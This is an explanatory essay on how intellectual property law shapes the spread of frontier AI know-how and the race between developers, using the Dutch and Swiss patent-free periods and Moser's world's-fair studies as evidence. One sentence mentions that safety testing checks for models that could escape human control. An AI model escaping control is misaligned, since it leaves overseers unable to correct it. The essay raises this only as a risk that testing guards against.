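# Would weaker legal protection of frontier AI know-how speed up its spread and the race to build it?

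## What AI know-how consists of and which laws protect it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build these systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each knows things its rivals would pay a great deal to learn, such as how it designed its models, what data it trained them on and which expensive experiments failed. A developer's know-how is this information together with the skill of the people who use it.

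Developers protect their know-how with security measures, contracts and several branches of law, and people disagree about how strong the legal protection should be. In *Protecting Our Edge*, testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, Jensen urged Congress to make it a crime to collect a model's answers and train a rival model on them in breach of the provider's terms. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, worried instead that developers could keep safety information from the public by calling it a trade secret. Such disagreements depend partly on how the law affects the spread of AI capability and the race between developers. Those effects depend on what know-how can be taken and which law, if any, covers it.

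### What there is to take

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, separates the trained model from the algorithms, data and hardware used to make it. Toner leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

The trained model is a file of numbers called the model weights. For a leading system such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the file probably runs to several terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, but getting it out of a company's network unnoticed is harder, and Toner calls the theft "non-trivial but possible". Anyone with the file and enough chips to run it has the model's abilities without the team, the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. They can also modify the model and build on it.

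Algorithmic secrets are privately held methods and insights for designing and training models, such as the architecture, the order of training steps, small practical tricks, and ideas that nobody has tried yet. A secret may be as short as one sentence. An intruder who got into OpenAI's internal messaging in 2023 stole some, but Toner observes that they more often spread when researchers change employers. A good training method may well be worth more to a serious competitor than a stolen weights file, because the method helps with every model the competitor builds afterwards, while the file contains only one version of one model.

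Some of researchers' knowledge is tacit, meaning skill that they learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as a feel for when a training run is going wrong. Hackers cannot copy this knowledge, but researchers take it with them when they move.

Training data includes both bulk text and more refined material. The bulk text runs to trillions of words, much of it scraped from the public internet, where a patient rival can scrape it again. The refined material includes examples that experts wrote for training and large collections of rankings in which people or AI systems compared possible answers. In the spring of 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies such material to the leading American developers. Developers closely guard even descriptions of their data. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) discusses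 a lawsuit in which xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is challenging a California law that requires it to publish high-level information about its training data.

Hardware designs, the plans for the chips that do the computing, are easy to copy. Linwei Ding, whom a jury convicted in January 2026, took a large volume of files from Google, many of them about its AI chips. But the designs are hard to use. They have limited value to anyone without access to a leading-edge factory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC operates nearly all of those.

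Hattingh points out that knowledge of what does not work can also be a valuable secret, and so can the fact that a developer has achieved some capability. A follower who learns that the capability is possible no longer has to wonder whether to pursue it.

### What each kind of law forbids

A patent is a temporary right, granted by a government, to exclude others from using an invention. The right is strong. Sprankling's *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* explains that it lasts twenty years, that few defences exist against it, and that infringement is a matter of strict liability, so a rival who independently develops the same invention in good faith still infringes. But the threshold for getting a patent is high, and in return for the right the applicant must publish how the invention works.

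Under the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), almost any business or technical information qualifies as a trade secret, without a government grant, if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it has economic value because others who could profit from it neither know it nor can readily find it out by proper means. Misappropriation covers acquiring the secret by improper means, and also using or disclosing it while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came from a thief or from someone with a duty to keep it secret. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and persuading someone to break a promise of secrecy. Reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it was made, is lawful, and so is independent discovery. Allowing independent discovery leaves a large gap in the protection, because several rich laboratories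 are working on the same problems at once.

Two federal statutes enforce these rules. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes theft of trade secrets a crime, with up to ten years in prison for ordinary commercial theft and up to fifteen if the thief intends or knows that a foreign government will benefit. An organisation guilty of the foreign-government offence faces a fine of up to $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater. That value includes the research costs it avoided. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner sue in federal court. A judge can order the defendant to stop and award damages for the owner's loss and the defendant's gain, plus up to twice that amount in further damages if the taking was wilful and malicious. In extraordinary circumstances, the judge can have property seized before the defendant hears of the case. The statutes apply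 to conduct abroad only if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if an act furthering the offence took place in the United States.

Trade secrets are hardest to separate from general skill when an employee leaves. Villasenor (2025) writes in *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race* that an engineer who has spent five years developing algorithms for one company may not take them along, but may use the general knowledge, skill and experience gained there to create new ones for a competitor. The 2016 Act tends to favour the employee. A judge may not use it to stop someone from taking a job, and any conditions on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows". A court order under the Act also may not conflict with a state law that protects people's freedom to work in their trade. California,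 home to most of the large American developers, has such a law. When the secret is one sentence long, it is not obvious how anyone could show that it is separate from the employee's general skill.

Copyright gives AI know-how only limited protection. It covers the particular expression in code or a document but not the underlying ideas, so a researcher who writes new code for a remembered training method does not infringe copyright, though trade secret law may still apply. Copyright also generally requires a human author. This makes it hard for a developer to claim copyright in its model's answers, and it may be hard to claim in the weights too, since an automated process sets them.

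That leaves contract. A model's customers accept its provider's terms of service, and according to Jensen, OpenAI's terms prohibit using the model's outputs to develop competing models. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, and in practice the quickest remedy is to close the account. Separately, breaking into a company's computers is a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, whether or not the intruder finds a trade secret there.

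### Why developers choose secrecy over patents

Of all these, AI developers rely most on trade secrets, supported by contracts. Wright, on the blog of the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, gives practical reasons for this. Trade secret protection requires no application, waiting or disclosure, and it lasts as long as the secret does. A patent can take years to obtain, and by then the technology may have no commercial value. Much of what gives an AI company its advantage, such as its data or its record of failed approaches, cannot be patented at all, and courts may strike down patents that are granted. Reliance on trade secrets seems to be growing. Ritti (2026), in *US patent headwinds driving trade secret shift, foreign enforcement*, reports an analysis by the consultancy Cornerstone Research, which found that innovators increasingly use trade secrets for AI systems and algorithms because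 patents alone have protected these poorly in the United States.

Patents suit inventions that rivals could reverse engineer, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, because secrecy would fail for those anyway. A training method, by contrast, runs inside a data centre and leaves few visible traces in the product, so competitors could learn it from a published patent and use it with little risk of discovery. Sprankling notes that an invention made by AI is unpatentable unless a human contributed significantly. Frontier companies increasingly use their own models to automate their own work, according to Toner. A company can protect whatever those models invent unaided only by keeping it secret.

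Developers do hold some patents. IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) found nine granted to OpenAI by August 2024, all in the United States, some within nine or ten months of filing. *OpenAI Patents*, by the analytics firm GreyB, put the total in 2026 at 140 worldwide, 46 of them granted. IPKat took the speed as a sign that OpenAI might intend to enforce its patents or bargain with them. OpenAI has since pledged in *Our approach to patents* (2025) to use them "only" defensively, so long as the other party does not bring or threaten claims against it or "engage in activities that harm us or our users". The last condition could cover a lot, and Crouch (2024), a patent law commentator writing when the pledge was new, thought it might prove more public relations than commitment. Even if so, the patents look like bargaining chips for a future dispute, and they are not what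 keeps competitors from building a frontier model today.

### Legal protection and practical secrecy

Practical secrecy is how hard it is to learn something, regardless of the law. A company in a country with no trade secret law could still lock its servers, limit each researcher to one part of a project and pay people well enough to stay. Legal protection, however, depends on practical secrecy. Trade secret law protects only information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to hide, and the legal right ends once competitors generally know the information.

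So the law adds protection only where a person could take a secret in practice and a court could reach that person afterwards. That includes an engineer in San Francisco with a career to lose, but mostly excludes a hacker working for a foreign state. Against the hacker, a developer has little besides its own security. That security was far from complete in 2024, when RAND, a policy research institute, found many improvements that companies could make at once.

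Companies can also replace one kind of protection with the other. A developer that trusts the courts can let its researchers talk freely across teams. If the law became weaker, the developer might split up projects, share less with partners and publish less, and some knowledge would then spread more slowly. A company can protect different parts of its know-how differently. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, but they usually withhold the data, source code or methods behind them, as Villasenor points out, and want trade secret law to protect what they keep secret.

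### Three meanings of "weaker protection"

"Weaker protection" could mean any of three changes, and evidence about one of them may not carry over to the others.

Weaker legal protection could mean having no patents. Several countries industrialised without them, so this change has the longest historical record. It would remove a right that frontier AI developers hardly use.

Weaker legal protection could mean weakening trade secret law, on which developers do rely: lighter penalties, a narrower definition of a secret, more freedom for departing employees, or a duty to disclose. The Constitution would limit what an American legislature could do, because courts treat trade secrets as property and the Constitution restricts the taking of property without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the leading case that Hattingh discusses, the Supreme Court held that the government could be taking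 a company's property if it published data submitted under a promise of confidentiality, but not if it published data submitted after the promise no longer applied. Hattingh adds that even if a disclosure law does take property, it need not be struck down if the company has a way to seek compensation. Protection could also weaken without new legislation. Information that is "readily ascertainable" is not a trade secret, and Sprankling expects courts to judge this increasingly by what an AI system could find out, rather than what a person could.

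Weaker protection could also mean having no right to stop others from learning from a model's outputs. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and existing law already offers little protection against it. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a post on the law firm Beck Reed Riden's blog, treats as open questions whether what distillation extracts can be a trade secret and whether extracting it can be misappropriation. Toner acknowledges that recreating a competitor's training data this way might count as acquiring a secret by improper means. A defendant would presumably reply that studying a product's behaviour is reverse engineering, which the statute permits. If the defendant is right, the provider has little protection beyond its terms of service, so weaker protection in this sense would be close to the present position, and current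 proposals, such as Jensen's, would strengthen the law.

### From law to time for safety

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the first developer that has it to others. The time between the leader reaching a capability and a follower reaching it is the follower's lag, or equivalently the leader's lead. Racing means spending more, or taking less care, because a rival might get there first. The argument that weaker law would be dangerous depends on four claims, any of which could be wrong: that weaker law increases leakage, that more leakage shortens the lag, that a shorter lag strengthens the incentive to race, and that racing leaves less time for safety work.

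Weaker legal protection would not necessarily increase leaks of AI know-how if the law never covered the way the know-how leaks, or if companies respond by restricting access to it more tightly.

Leakage shortens a follower's lag only if it gets the follower to a capability sooner than other routes would. Suppose a follower needs eight months to reach a capability through its own research, and a stolen training method would cut that to five. A law that prevents the theft would add at most three months to the lag. It would add nothing if the follower could also reach the capability in five months by hiring the right people or by distillation.

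The link from lag to racing is the least certain, because a shorter lag has two opposing effects. A lead that will soon vanish is worth less, so a developer has less reason to spend heavily on winning it. But a leader with a rival close behind has more reason to hurry. Which effect is larger depends on how much a developer gains by being first and how much of that gain it keeps once others catch up.

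A longer lag also gives the leading developer more time for safety testing, whatever its effect on incentives. A developer six months ahead could spend three months testing a model before building the next one and still be in front, which a developer three weeks ahead could not do. The frontier companies' own documents, which Toner cites, describe the dangers such testing would check for, including models that could help amateurs carry out bioterror attacks or that could escape human control. However, a developer with a long lead may prefer to use the time to extend it.

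## What happened in countries that had no patents

The Netherlands and Switzerland both industrialised without patents in the late nineteenth century, and they are the closest historical equivalent to a trial of weaker protection. *Industrialization without national patents* (Schiff, 1971), which historians still treat as the standard work, covers the Netherlands from 1869 to 1912 and Switzerland from 1850 to 1907. Both economies did well, but that does not settle whether weaker protection speeds up the spread of technology. Without patents, people may invent as much as they would have anyway, switch to inventing things that are hard to copy, or get foreign technology sooner and more cheaply. Only the speed of getting foreign technology bears directly on diffusion, and it is the hardest of the three to measure.

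### The Netherlands, 1869 to 1912

The Dutch had a patent law from 1817. Stokvis (1993), in *Industrialisering en technische creativiteit*, describes it as designed to benefit the national economy rather than inventors. The government granted a patent only when it thought the grant useful, and the patent lapsed if the inventor obtained one in another country, since the Netherlands then no longer had the invention to itself. Most patents still went to foreigners. Between 1851 and 1865 the government granted about 140 a year, 14 of them to Dutch people.

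A foreigner's patent also barred imports of the product, so the Dutch could get it only if someone made it in the Netherlands. Critics complained that the local patent holder often understood the invention too poorly to help anyone make it, which left the country with neither the product nor the knowledge. Liberals, who had been gaining influence since 1848, saw patents as one more restriction on trade, and parliament abolished them in 1869. Opponents of abolition warned that other countries might stop protecting Dutch inventors. Supporters replied that they rarely heard of anyone patenting a Dutch invention abroad.

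For decades hardly anyone in Dutch industry asked for the patent law to be restored. A small association of engineers and technicians began campaigning for it in 1887, but when employers' organisations discussed the association's proposal in 1890, they could not decide whether to support it. Within a few years the association had lost its energy.

Pressure from abroad finally led the Netherlands to adopt a new patent law. In 1883 the country had joined the Paris Union, a treaty organisation whose members give each other's inventors the same rights as their own. The Dutch had no patent rights to give, but the treaty also covered trade marks, which mattered to exporters such as the chocolate maker Van Houten. Other members resented this, and a foreign diplomat whispered to a Dutch representative that his people were a nation of highway robbers. According to Stokvis, members of parliament voted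 for the law in 1910 mainly to keep on good terms with other governments, and they also feared that Dutch brands would lose their protection if the country were expelled from the Union. The law took effect in 1912, and in the first months Dutch applicants filed only 16.2% of the applications.

### Switzerland before 1888, and its chemical industry before 1907

Switzerland had tried patents only briefly, from 1801 to 1803. Later, a national patent law required a constitutional amendment, and therefore a popular vote, because the cantons kept every legal power that the constitution did not give to the federal government. There was also little demand for a patent law. Chachereau (2022), in *Les débuts du système suisse des brevets d'invention (1873-1914)*, quotes a claim in an 1866 Lausanne newspaper that patents were contrary to the general interest of Swiss industry, a view widely shared by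 the country's economic and political elites.

This changed after 1877, when a motion in parliament opened a ten-year argument. Chachereau reconstructs it in *Corriger ce que le système des brevets peut avoir de trop restrictif* from federal archives, petitions and newspapers. Watchmakers and embroiderers campaigned for patents, as did machine builders, though less unanimously, and some of the most influential business figures in Zurich. The economy was in crisis, and they hoped patents would push Swiss firms to specialise and compete on quality. The makers of synthetic dyes, most of them in Basel and Geneva, opposed patents, as did the bleachers, dyers and cloth printers who bought the dyes and expected to pay more for them. Cotton manufacturers were divided, and the silk weavers of Zurich leaned against patents because they feared machines would become more expensive.

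In July 1882 voters narrowly rejected the patent amendment, with 52.5% against. The same ballot included a law on epidemics that would have made parents vaccinate their children, which only 21.1% supported. Observers at the time thought the vaccination law's unpopularity had caused the patent amendment to fail too. But in Glarus, a canton that depended on dyeing and printing cloth, just 13.8% voted for patents, which looks like opposition to patents themselves.

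Supporters of patents then promised to leave chemistry out. In 1886 Johann Heinrich Bühler-Honegger, the director of a textile machinery factory, came up with a clause that would do this by protecting only inventions that a physical model could represent. Dyes were excluded because they have no shape to model. With this clause the amendment won 77.8% of the vote in 1887, and parliament passed the law in 1888. In 1889 the patent office refused a patent on a textile fibre made from pine needles, because a loose mass of fibres has no regular form. A few weeks later it granted one on cloth woven from the same fibre.

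A second amendment in 1905 and a new law in 1907 extended patents to chemical processes. Penrose (1951), in *The Economics of the International Patent System*, attributes the 1907 law to diplomatic pressure from Germany, which acted for its own chemical industry and threatened Switzerland with economic sanctions. Chachereau finds that demands from Swiss groups were by far the main reason for the law of 1888, and rejects the stronger claim that foreigners forced patents on the Swiss from the start. The two accounts concern different laws, so both can be right. German pressure may not fully explain even the 1907 law, since by about 1900 some Swiss chemical manufacturers wanted patents too.

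### How much people invented

Nobody can count patents in a country that grants none. Schiff could look at the patents Dutch and Swiss inventors took out abroad, but that leaves out everything they chose not to patent. In *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?* (2003; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2005), Moser found a better record in the catalogues of two world's fairs, London's Crystal Palace Exhibition of 1851 and Philadelphia's Centennial Exhibition of 1876.

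Local committees chose the fairs' exhibits, admitting fewer than a third of applicants, and international juries of experts gave prizes to the most novel and useful. Exhibitors did not need a patent. Moser classified almost 33,000 exhibits by country and industry, and ran the main comparisons on northern European countries, which resemble each other in climate, religion and culture. In these comparisons, the countries without patents are Switzerland and Denmark in 1851, and Switzerland and the Netherlands in 1876. Denmark gave rudimentary protection to a few manufacturing processes in 1851, but Moser treated this as no protection.

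Evidence from world's fairs suggests that inventors in these countries did well without patents. In 1851 Switzerland sent 110 exhibits per million inhabitants and Denmark sent 37. *Patent Laws and Innovation* (Moser 2012), a later survey, reports a mean of 55 and a median of 36 for all countries. By 1876 the Swiss figure had risen to 168, against a mean of 87 and a median of 61. Swiss exhibits also won prizes more often than average in 1851, at a rate of 43% against a mean of 35%. In 1876 the Dutch had the highest rate of any country, winning prizes for 86% of their exhibits against a mean of 46%.

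These numbers show that invention can continue without patents, but they are much weaker evidence that patents made no difference. In Moser's simplest regression, countries without patents sent about a sixth as many exhibits as countries with long patents. After adjusting for population, the estimate is about a fifth fewer, but the standard error is large, and the true figure could plausibly be anything from a third as many exhibits to nearly twice as many. The sample has only 22 country observations, and all the countries without patents are small, so the regression cannot cleanly separate the effect of having no patents from the effect of being small.

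Exhibits are also an imperfect measure. A catalogue entry counts as one whether it describes a new engine or a sample of glazed paper. Britain's commissioners allotted floor space partly by their own view of how inventive each country was, though countries could ask for more. The Dutch prize rate may reflect selection as much as invention, because a committee that ships only its best work across the Atlantic will win prizes for a large share of it. Some inventors may have stayed away for fear of copying, but this was probably rare. When Switzerland held a national exhibition at Zurich in 1883, still without a patent law, only 50 of 5,000 exhibitors withdrew for that reason.

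Other evidence makes the Dutch look less inventive. Stokvis, using Schiff's figures, reports that the Dutch applied for fewer foreign patents per head between 1900 and 1912 than the Danes, Norwegians, Belgians or Swiss. The lack of a patent law doesn't easily explain this, since the Swiss had also gone without one for most of the nineteenth century and were patenting abroad in large numbers. Stokvis's explanation is that Dutch engineers mostly worked for the state, on waterways and later railways; about three quarters of them did so between 1842 and 1864. Dutch scientists won four Nobel prizes between 1901 and 1910, but the country had almost no industry that could turn their physics into products.

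### What they invented

Moser's clearer result is about what kinds of things people invented. In 1851, scientific instruments, including watches, made up 27% of Swiss exhibits and 23% of Danish ones. The share was at most about a seventh in every other country compared, and 8% in Britain, the most industrialised.

Moser's explanation is that instruments were easy to keep secret. At the Crystal Palace, twelve German experts tried and failed to reconstruct one Swiss inventor's watch springs. From 1823 to 1840, a group of Swiss watchmakers kept an agreement to take no apprentices, so that nobody could carry their method away. English inventors, who could choose between patents and secrecy, mentioned a patent for 9% of their instruments, 10% of their food products and 39% of their manufacturing machinery. An inventor without access to patents therefore gives up much less by working on instruments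 than by working on machines.

With only two countries, the pattern could be a coincidence, and Swiss watchmaking predates the debate over patents. Moser answers that watchmaking had not been a Swiss strength for long before the fair. In the early nineteenth century, watchmakers in the Jura were so short of work that local authorities tried to retrain them. Denmark's very similar pattern also supports the argument, because Denmark, unlike Switzerland, is flat and surrounded by sea.

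The Dutch case looks like a better test because the law changed there, but a good part of the Dutch shift towards food processing would probably have happened under the old law. Food processing rose from 11% of Dutch exhibits in 1851 to 37% in 1876, by the highest of the slightly different figures in Moser's paper. It was another field that suited secrecy, as Dutch margarine makers found. But that period starts 18 years before the Netherlands abolished patents, and food's share also grew in countries with patents. Moser estimates that it rose there from 4% to nearly 16%, a proportionally bigger increase than the Dutch one. The Dutch share rose by more percentage points, and abolition may account for some of that.

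Still, the instrument figures matter for the spread of technology. Abolishing patents lets rivals legally copy the inventions they can see, but it also gives inventors a reason to work on inventions they can keep secret.

The watchmakers had flourished without patents, but after 1877 they were among the loudest in asking for them. Moser notes that instrument making became mechanised between the two fairs, and that further progress depended on new machinery, which was hard to keep secret. An industry's need for patents can therefore change within a generation, so how a country fared without them in 1851 is not a reliable guide to how it would fare without them in 1880.

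### How quickly foreign technology arrived

The Basel dye makers are the best-known copyists of the period. Factories elsewhere began making synthetic dyes on an industrial scale in 1856. From the 1860s, Swiss firms copied the products of French, British and increasingly German competitors, whose patents had no force in Switzerland. Chachereau reports that in 1860 a kilogram of the red dye fuchsine cost 500 francs in Switzerland and between 1,000 and 1,500 in France, so Swiss cloth printers could buy it for half the French price or less.

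Fuchsine prices show that Swiss buyers escaped the French price within a few years of the industry's beginnings, but not how many months longer they would have waited under a patent. We can roughly estimate the delay for light bulbs. After long litigation, Edison's company won full recognition of its basic lamp patent in the United States and Britain, and partial recognition in France and Germany. British competitors then had to join the Edison company, stop production until the patent expired in 1893, or move to a country where it did not apply. Gerard Philips had planned a Dutch factory with one of these British firms, but the plan fell through, and in 1891 he started his own company, building on British inventions. Stokvis thinks he would very probably not have done so if the Netherlands had had a patent law, because he would have been sued at once. Philips gained about two years over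 a firm that waited for the British patent to expire.

Philips stayed a follower for a long time. It was good at getting new ideas into production. Between 1908 and 1912, before anyone had established clear patent rights in a new metal-filament lamp, Philips earned so much from it that the company could bargain from a strong position when the European makers pooled their patents. But when Philips agreed to cooperate with General Electric in 1913, it had so little research to offer that a free exchange made little sense. Its own laboratory produced significant results only in the 1920s.

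Companies that were legally free to copy a technology were not always able to. Royal Dutch, the oil company that later became part of Shell, used American methods to drill and refine oil in the Dutch East Indies, and for years it depended on American craftsmen to carry them out. In 1893 its managers brought in two young technologists to work on refining, but they left within months because the Americans gave them no say. The company lacked tacit knowledge, which abolishing patents does not supply. The Basel dye industry may have had an easier time because skilled people came to it. Johann Rudolf Geigy, who owned a dye factory there, told a congress in 1883 that Switzerland had been neutral territory to which chemists from Germany and France could withdraw.

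Geigy's remark comes from *The Relationship Between Patents and Development*, in which Public Eye, a Swiss campaign group, combined quotations from industrialists of the time. The sources include an 1881 petition from a Basel chemical firm, with 143 signatures from the industry, and an 1883 anti-patent pamphlet that Geigy helped to produce. Another source, an 1869 book by Professor Victor Böhmert, calls Switzerland the most industrialised country in the world for its population. The pamphlet argues that modern Swiss industry could not have survived without patents if they were as vital as their supporters claimed.

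The signatories were defending a business that depended on copying, and some of what they and their successors said does not hold up. Geigy predicted that the chemical industry would probably emigrate if a patent law passed, but the industry stayed after one passed in 1907. An 1892 opinion written for the industry's association credited chemical manufacturers with defeating the 1882 amendment, but the industry employed 0.3% of the workforce, and the vaccination law is a more likely cause. The admissions of copying are easier to believe. Two professors reported in 1862 that the silk industry had routinely imitated foreign patterns in its early days, and Chachereau's archival work independently confirms that the dye makers copied.

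Patents can also bring technology into a country. In *Technology transfer via foreign patents in Germany, 1843–77*, Donges and Selgert (2018) collected more than 1,400 foreign patents granted in Baden, a German state on the Swiss border. They concluded that these patents were an important way to import technology, especially in textiles and machine building. Foreigners filed there when they faced competition and a risk of imitation. It is hard to know how many of these inventions would have reached Baden through copying if it had granted no patents, like Switzerland.

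### Countries that chose their own law

Comparisons between countries are also skewed because a country that expects to gain from copying is more likely to permit it. Its success will therefore overstate what another country could expect from the same policy. The Netherlands and Switzerland both went without patents for reasons related to their industries. One argument for abolition in the Netherlands was that foreigners held nine tenths of the patents. Switzerland's final law closely followed what the lobbies wanted, protecting watchmakers and exempting dye makers.

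Moser argues that this was less of a problem around 1851 than later. Most European states had adopted their patent laws decades earlier, for political reasons or out of legal tradition, before industries had learned to lobby over them. That seems a fair defence of the 1851 comparison, but it applies less well to the Dutch figures of 1876 and not at all to the Basel dye makers.

After defeating Austria in 1866, Prussia annexed Hanover, Hesse-Kassel, Nassau and Frankfurt, and immediately replaced their patent systems with its own. This was closer to an experiment, because the territories had not chosen the new law and Prussia had annexed them for military and geographical reasons, not economic ones. Prussian examiners were strict, rejecting any application whose basic idea had already appeared in print. They even turned down the Siemens-Martin process for making steel.

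*The Consequences of Radical Patent-Regime Change* (Donges and Selgert, 2021) compared changes in the annexed districts after annexation with changes over the same years in districts that were already Prussian. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a boom, drops out of the comparison. In the annexed districts, patents per head fell steeply, but exhibits per head at the world's fairs of 1873 and 1876 rose relative to the fair of 1862. The rise came in technologies where fewer patents remained in force, which fits the explanation that firms were free to use methods that patents had previously blocked.

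This is the best historical evidence that less patent protection can increase innovation, because it answers the objection that countries choose their own laws. But the change was smaller than the Dutch one, since Prussia granted fewer patents but did not abolish them. Prussia also charged lower fees and offered inventors a much larger home market, either of which might have encouraged innovation by itself. Joining a bigger state changed other things too, but the result held when Donges and Selgert checked for the effects of railways, political unification and other reforms. Prussia was still behind Britain at this time, so here too the country that gained was catching up.

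The study ends in 1877, when a single patent law for all of Germany replaced the Prussian one. Germany then overtook every other country in synthetic dyes. Cramer's *Patent Law, Research, and Competitiveness* reports that historians usually credit this success to patent law together with universities that trained large numbers of chemists. If they are right, a stronger patent law helped Germany take the lead in dyes within a few decades of a period when it was catching up and innovated more with fewer patents. The order of events also fits another explanation, that industries ask for protection after they succeed. German chemical firms did lobby for a reform of the patent law in 1891.

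### A follower's gain and a leader's choice

The Dutch and the Swiss gave up patents at home while the rest of the industrial world kept them. A Swiss inventor could still get a patent in Germany or Britain, and Penrose notes that the Swiss took out a surprisingly large number of foreign patents per head. Those foreign rights might be worth more than domestic ones to a small country with large exports. Access to foreign patents matters less for Moser's data, because until the Paris Union of 1883 most countries discriminated against foreign applicants and patenting abroad was prohibitively expensive. It matters a lot for the later decades, including the whole history of Philips before 1912.

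The inventors whom the Dutch and the Swiss copied also lost very little, because those markets were small. By Moser's figures, the Netherlands and Switzerland together had about 6.6 million people in 1876, compared with about 69 million in Britain and France. A French dye maker could not enforce a patent in Basel, but could still enforce it in Paris and try to keep Swiss copies out of France. The prospect of losing a few Swiss customers would not have deterred anyone from doing the research.

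These cases can't show what would have happened if the leading country had dropped its patents, because Britain, the leader for most of the period, kept its patents throughout. Without them, its inventors would have lost protection in their largest market, and might have invented less or kept more secret. Follower countries could have copied whatever was visible, but over time there might have been less to copy. Invention might instead have sped up, as it seems to have done in Hanover.

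For frontier AI, whether a country is ahead or behind therefore matters more than the fact that it once managed without patents. A government whose companies are behind, and which declines to enforce American developers' rights, would be in roughly the position of Switzerland in 1870. Its companies could expect to gain from copying if they could see what to copy and had people skilled enough to use it. The United States would be in Britain's position if it weakened the protection of its own developers. It would also probably be weakening trade secret law, which the Dutch and Swiss episodes did not test.

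## Whether secrecy or patents spread knowledge faster

A patent office publishes the invention, so rivals can study it, but they need a license from the owner to use it before the patent expires. If the owner keeps the invention secret instead, rivals have to figure out how it works themselves, but may then use it immediately.

Whether secrecy or a patent delays rivals longer depends on how hard the invention is to reverse engineer. British and American patents in 1851 lasted fourteen years. If a rival could copy a product after a month of study, secrecy would have delayed the rival by a month and a patent by fourteen years. If copying would have taken thirty years, a patent would have let rivals use the invention sixteen years sooner, and they could have built on its published description in the meantime. Abolishing patents should therefore speed up the use of inventions that are easy to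 copy and slow the spread of those that are hard to copy.

The slowing is smaller than it looks, because inventors choose between patents and secrecy. Moser (2007), in *Why Don't Inventors Patent?*, describes the choice with a model. Let V be the profit an invention could bring over the life of a patent, p the share the inventor can keep with a patent, s the share with secrecy, and C the cost of patenting. The inventor patents if (p − s) × V is at least C. Suppose V is £10,000 and p is 60%. If the invention is easy to copy, s might be 10%, and patenting gains the inventor £5,000 before costs. If it is hard to copy, s might be 59%, and patenting gains only £100 before costs, which is about what the official fees alone were in Britain.

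Abolishing patents slows the spread of knowledge only for inventions that would otherwise have been patented and that rivals would need years to work out. It makes no difference to inventors who keep their work secret even when they could patent it. John Pemberton, who invented Coca-Cola in 1886, never patented the recipe, although a patent would have put it in the public domain in 1903.

### Margarine and sewing machines

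The French chemist Hippolyte Mège Mouriès showed two Dutch entrepreneurs, Jurgens and van den Bergh, how to make margarine from suet, believing that a patent protected him. But the Netherlands had abolished patents in 1869, and the two Dutchmen began manufacturing margarine in 1871.

The Dutch could use Mège Mouriès's disclosure freely because their country had no patent law, which clearly sped things up. But he talked to them only because he thought he had a patent. Inventors would probably stop sharing their know-how once they learned that Dutch law didn't protect it.

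Jurgens and van den Bergh later fell out. Van den Bergh improved the taste of his margarine and kept the method secret, and Jurgens could not reproduce it until 1905. The delay began some time after 1871, so it lasted at most 34 years. If van den Bergh had taken out a fifteen-year patent, as the old Dutch law had allowed, Jurgens could have read the method straight away and used it years before 1905. But van den Bergh might well have preferred secrecy even if a patent had been available. This is only one story about a single product, but it shows both effects in the same industry within a few years.

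Patents caused most of the delay in the spread of sewing machines. In 1850 Isaac Singer needed eleven days to reverse engineer a rival's machine. But Elias Howe's 1846 American patent covered almost any sewing machine worth selling. After a court upheld it in 1852, Howe charged a royalty of $25 per machine, about a fifth of the average price. Other manufacturers sued over their own patents, and for a time production nearly stopped. Without patents, any competent mechanic could have copied a machine and sold it within weeks.

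The main owners of sewing machine patents ended their fighting in 1856 by pooling the patents. The license fee fell to $5 for members and $15 for everyone else. But Moser reports that the machines' speed in stitches per minute then improved more slowly, and recovered its pace only when the pool dissolved in 1877. Patents can therefore slow an industry even after their owners agree to share them, if outsiders have to pay more.

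Some machines could also be kept secret for a while. In 1820 Thomas Hancock invented a machine that recycled scraps of rubber. He hid it and made the workers swear an oath of silence, so customers saw only the rubber. The secret lasted until 1832, and once it was out, competitors copied the machine almost immediately. How long an invention can stay secret therefore depends on whether rivals can obtain the invention itself or only what it produces.

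### Which inventions people patented

If inventors choose in this way, they should patent mainly what is easy to copy. *Innovation without Patents* (Moser, 2012) tested this on more than 8,000 British and American innovations shown at world's fairs between 1851 and 1915. In 1851, 89% of the British exhibits had no patent. The American share was similar, at about 85%, although official patent fees were $618 in the United States and as much as $37,000 in Britain (in 2000 dollars).

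Whether inventors patented depended much more on their industry than on their country. Fewer than 5% of British chemical exhibits had a patent, compared with 20% of manufacturing machinery exhibits. The machinery figure is uncertain, since Moser's earlier estimates were higher (30% in the 2007 version), but the rate for machinery is well above the rate for chemicals in each version. American inventors used and avoided patents in the same industries as the British.

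Chemists could rely on secrecy because nobody could analyse their products. The dye madder red took some thirty secret steps to make, with ingredients that included rancid oil, sheep dung and ox blood, and for centuries European dyers failed to copy it. Then chemical analysis improved. August Kekulé described the ring structure of benzene in 1865, and Dmitri Mendeleev published the periodic table in 1869. A competent chemist could now find out much more about what was in a rival's product.

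American chemical inventors responded by patenting more. The share of their exhibits with a patent rose from zero in 1851 to 5% in 1876, 19% in 1893 and 20% in 1915. For manufacturing machinery, the share stayed between 44% and 49%.

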